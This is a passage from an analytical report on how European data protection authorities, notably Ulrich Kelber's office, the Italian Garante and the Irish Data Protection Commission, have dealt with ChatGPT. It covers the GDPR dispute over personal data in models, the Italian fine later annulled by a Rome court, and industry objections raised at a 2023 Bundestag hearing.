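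The replies differ most on who has to prove what. BVDW (2025), which represents the digital industry, stressed that language models are not databases holding personal data in retrievable form. *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), from the industry association Bitkom, accepted the EDPB's case-by-case test and said developers should demonstrate that extraction is unlikely. The civil society group D64 (2025) wanted authorities to treat every model as processing personal data unless its provider can prove otherwise. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an article from the law firm VISCHER, had proposed that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the output, so the same model could contain personal data for one company and none for another.

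The dispute makes little practical difference to Kelber's false CV, because the agency has to correct the output in either case and nobody can reliably correct the weights. It matters more when the information is true. If a model has memorised a woman's private address, under Hamburg's view she has to demand a filter from each company whose chatbot might reveal it, while under the EDPB's view she has a claim concerning the model itself. The dispute also matters to companies. Hamburg's authority holds that unlawful training does not make another company's use of the model unlawful, and this position is easiest to defend if the model contains no personal data.

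Kelber is not known to have commented on the Hamburg paper, which appeared in the month he left office, but his written statement of 2023 suggests the opposite view. In it he asked developers to account for minors' data "contained in the model", which makes sense only if a model can contain such data, and he wanted measures to apply people's rights to the foundation model. However, he wrote this 14 months before the Hamburg paper, in answer to a question about the AI Act, and gave no technical argument for it. His former office described the problem in more detail in its 2025 guidance, which, according to the summary in Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026), warns that models can reproduce memorised personal data and that information embedded in them as statistical patterns is difficult to identify, change or remove.

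## Whether OpenAI could comply, and who could make it

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in the West to act against a chatbot. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see parts of other people's conversations. For nine hours it also exposed names, billing addresses and the last four digits of credit card numbers, according to iTnews Asia's *Germany could block ChatGPT if needed, says data protection chief*. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the case to press reports about this bug. On 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there the next day.

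### A possible block in Germany

On 3 April the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that a similar step was possible in principle in Germany, where the decision would fall to the states. Germany had asked Italy for more information, but nobody announced a ban.

It is unclear whether Kelber said this himself. iTnews Asia and VOA quote him directly, while Vietnam Insiders, a weaker source, attributes the same remark to one of his representatives. It is safest to treat the remark as his office's position.

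The remark was about the powers of data protection authorities. Article 58 GDPR lets them ban processing temporarily or permanently, so a German authority with good grounds could have done what the Garante did. Neither Kelber nor his office says in any of these reports that OpenAI was breaking the law.

The federal government (Bundesregierung) could not block ChatGPT under data protection law either. Members of the AfD, a far-right party, asked in the Bundestag whether the government planned to. Its written reply, *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (2023), left the decision to the independent data protection authorities.

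### How the case moved to Ireland

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU normally answers to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main EU establishment. OpenAI founded an Irish company on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, but that company did not yet provide ChatGPT to Europeans. Until it did, each national authority could act within its own territory.

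In Germany this left the matter to the states, whose authorities coordinated through the DSK. Several, including those of Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein, sent OpenAI lists of questions in April 2023. Authorities in Spain, France and Poland also opened investigations. The Polish case began with a complaint by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about invented biographical details, similar to those in Kelber's CV, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

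In April 2023, the EDPB set up a ChatGPT taskforce to coordinate the many authorities that were asking similar questions. The taskforce could compare findings but had no power to fine or ban. The national investigations were still going on when its report appeared in May 2024.

By then OpenAI had opened a Dublin office (in September 2023) and told users that its Irish subsidiary would provide ChatGPT in the European Economic Area and Switzerland from 15 February 2024. On that day the Irish Data Protection Commission formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and so became the lead authority. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* describes the switch to the Irish subsidiary as an apparent effort to reduce friction with regulators.

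This made a German block much harder than it had been when Handelsblatt reported on it. A German authority can still act alone if a case affects people only in Germany, or if it needs to take urgent provisional measures under Article 66, which last three months at most. Otherwise it has to go through the Irish Data Protection Commission.

No German authority has published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT. By March 2026, only the Garante had done so in Europe, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. Several authorities sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland, but the judgment that mentions this does not name them, so it is unclear whether the German state authorities were among them.

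### The Italian fine and its annulment

The Italian ban worked quickly. On 11 April 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend it if OpenAI took several measures. DW's *EU* (2023) gives 30 April as the deadline and lists more transparency for users and a filter for minors among the conditions. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, offered people an opt-out from training and introduced an age check. ChatGPT was available in Italy again by the end of the month.

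The Garante continued to investigate what had happened before these changes. It opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024. It found that OpenAI had

- failed to notify it of the data breach of 20 March 2023
- not shown that it had identified a legal basis before it began processing personal data to train its models
- informed people inadequately in its privacy policy
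- set up no system to verify users' ages
- not carried out the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

OpenAI could have met nearly all of these duties. Reporting a breach, writing a clear notice and checking ages require no advance in machine learning, and OpenAI did two of the three within weeks once it had to. On legal basis, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not shown which basis it had chosen before it started. It did not find that no basis was available, and the following month the EDPB accepted that legitimate interests could cover training in some cases.

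The Garante's fine did not cover any breach of the accuracy principle. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a provider could correct or erase what a model has learned, which is the most technically difficult part of compliance.

Kelber might have disagreed with the Garante about age checks. In his written statement of May 2023, he rejected any requirement that users identify themselves to protect minors, because it would make anonymous use practically impossible. He preferred limits built into the system, like a search engine's safe mode, and education for children, parents and teachers. The two positions are compatible only if a service can check someone's age without learning who they are.

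On 18 March 2026 the court in Rome annulled the whole decision. It considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante no longer had the authority to decide (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

The GDPR does not expressly cover a company gaining its first EU establishment mid-case. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which is non-binding guidance. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the original authority has already taken a final decision. Ireland took the lead in February 2024, so the Garante's decision that November came about nine months too late.

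The Garante had tried to split the case by sending Dublin its files on continuing infringements and keeping those on infringements it considered complete before 15 February 2024. It defended this by pointing out that the 2019 opinion was mainly about continuing infringements. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". It also objected that, under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine the merits of each infringement before it could tell which authority was entitled to examine them.

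*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, finds this reasoning unpersuasive and warns that it leaves an enforcement gap for the period when ChatGPT was launched. The court has a good point about certainty, since companies and authorities need to know early which regulator is in charge. But its rule lets a company under investigation change its regulator by moving its European operations. How much harm this does depends on whether the new regulator takes up the old case.

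The judgment does not clear OpenAI. The law firm ADVANT Nctm notes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the allegations remain open and will presumably go to the Irish authority. In March, when Cross-Border Data Forum described the ruling, the Garante could still appeal. In June, ADVANT Nctm wrote that the Italian chapter was closed "for now".

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has shown that it can change a provider's behaviour without a fine. In 2024 it got Meta to pause AI training on public posts for nearly a year. It also went to the High Court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. In February 2026 it opened a formal inquiry into X over sexualised images made with Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2026). It is not known to have announced a similar inquiry into OpenAI, although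 it is handling noyb's two complaints about false statements.

### Whether AI systems can be controlled

Kelber made his most general comment on compliance when he rejected the claim, in a Future of Life Institute letter, that AI systems cannot be reliably controlled. He wrote that they certainly can be, with suitable regulation and supervision. He agreed with the letter that competent supervisory authorities were needed and that tech entrepreneurs without a democratic mandate should not be left to lead the debate.

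Kelber objected to the idea that society has to "adapt" to AI. He thought developers should build AI for the common good and in line with basic values. He had doubts about the six-month pause because of the lack of coordinated work on the letter's goals during that time.

The letter and Kelber's reply were partly about different kinds of control. The letter warned that developers themselves could not understand or predict their most powerful systems. Kelber was writing about legal control, in which a legislator sets rules and an authority enforces them. Italy had just exercised legal control over ChatGPT, which had returned there less than a month before he wrote, though he did not mention the case. An authority can switch off a chatbot in its country, but that does not make the chatbot's answers true. Kelber's reply is convincing about what states can do to companies, but it does not show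 that a developer can make a model behave as the law requires.

It also does not show that OpenAI complied. Kelber did not say in his written statement or at the hearing whether OpenAI had met its duties under the GDPR. His call for sanctions against developers suggests that he thought they could comply, or at least do much more than they were doing.

At the hearing on 24 May 2023, Kelber called the GDPR a good starting point, but he also wanted a more specialised legal framework. He said this should include an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, from the collection of data to the use of the system. He thought clear rules would also help companies bring their products to market.

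He offered to have his office supervise part of this work. He argued that data protection authorities already have to inspect any AI system that processes personal data, so they could check other requirements at the same time and spare companies a second inspection. For most private companies, however, state authorities would have done the inspections, not his office.

### Objections from industry and law

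Three experts who spoke before Kelber at the hearing worried that the planned rules would hurt European companies. They were talking mainly about the draft AI Act, but their arguments also apply to data protection duties.

Jonas Andrulis, head of the German AI developer Aleph Alpha, complained of vague legal terms and drafts that kept changing. He said a developer could not foresee or control what its customers did with a foundation model. He argued that nobody holds a computer's manufacturer responsible for nasty letters written on it. He wanted as little regulation as possible, with AI, copyright and data protection law kept clearly apart.

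Andrulis's comparison works for misuse by customers but is much less convincing for training data. A computer manufacturer does not fill its machines with text about millions of people before selling them, whereas a model developer chooses its sources and can document them, as Kelber wanted, whatever its customers do later.

Rasmus Rothe, chair of the German AI association KI Bundesverband, argued that more regulation would strengthen the large American cloud companies, which can pay hundreds of lawyers. He said investors were already choosing the United States because they expected more legal certainty there. He proposed self-certification and private testing bodies, which could adapt faster than a law. When a committee member asked what the AI Act's duties would cost, Rothe could not give a figure because the requirements kept changing. That supports his complaint about uncertainty but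 leaves his claim about costs unquantified.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, made a similar point about costs. Fixed costs weigh more heavily on a small company than on Google or Microsoft, and he feared that the rules would create a duopoly. For example, if meeting a duty cost €1 million a year, a company with €10 million in annual revenue would spend a tenth of it, while Google would spend a negligible share.

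Hacker also warned that Europeans could lose access to useful services. Google's chatbot Bard was then available in 180 countries but not in the EU, and he asked whether Europe would accept the same for a medical AI that saved lives elsewhere. Google released Bard in the EU that July, after a delay of some months. A similar delay could matter a great deal for a medical system.

Hacker favoured minimum standards for all foundation models and stricter rules for risky applications, whereas Andrulis wanted minimal rules. Hacker also reminded the committee that the GDPR already applied.

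Kelber did not reply directly to any of them. He had three minutes for his opening statement, and no committee member asked him a question afterwards. But he addressed several of their concerns. He supported certification and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test new systems under an authority's supervision. He also supported the AI Act's risk pyramid and wanted no barriers to market entry for the many low-risk systems at its base.

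This is a better reply to Rothe than to Andrulis. A start-up that uses a model to sort invoices would have few duties under Kelber's approach, but Aleph Alpha built foundation models, for which he wanted disclosure, documented processes and sanctions. He did not propose an exemption for small developers. In his written statement he argued against rigid criteria such as company size, because free and open systems were already evidence that powerful AI did not always need a large budget. That is a reasonable argument for regulating by risk, but it does not make a fixed cost easier for a small company to bear.

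Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, challenged the argument that developers cannot technically meet the requirements. She said that if engineers could not build a car with brakes, people would give up the car, not the brakes. Kelber did not say, in his written statement or at the hearing, what should happen to a foundation model if its developer could not enable people to exercise their rights.
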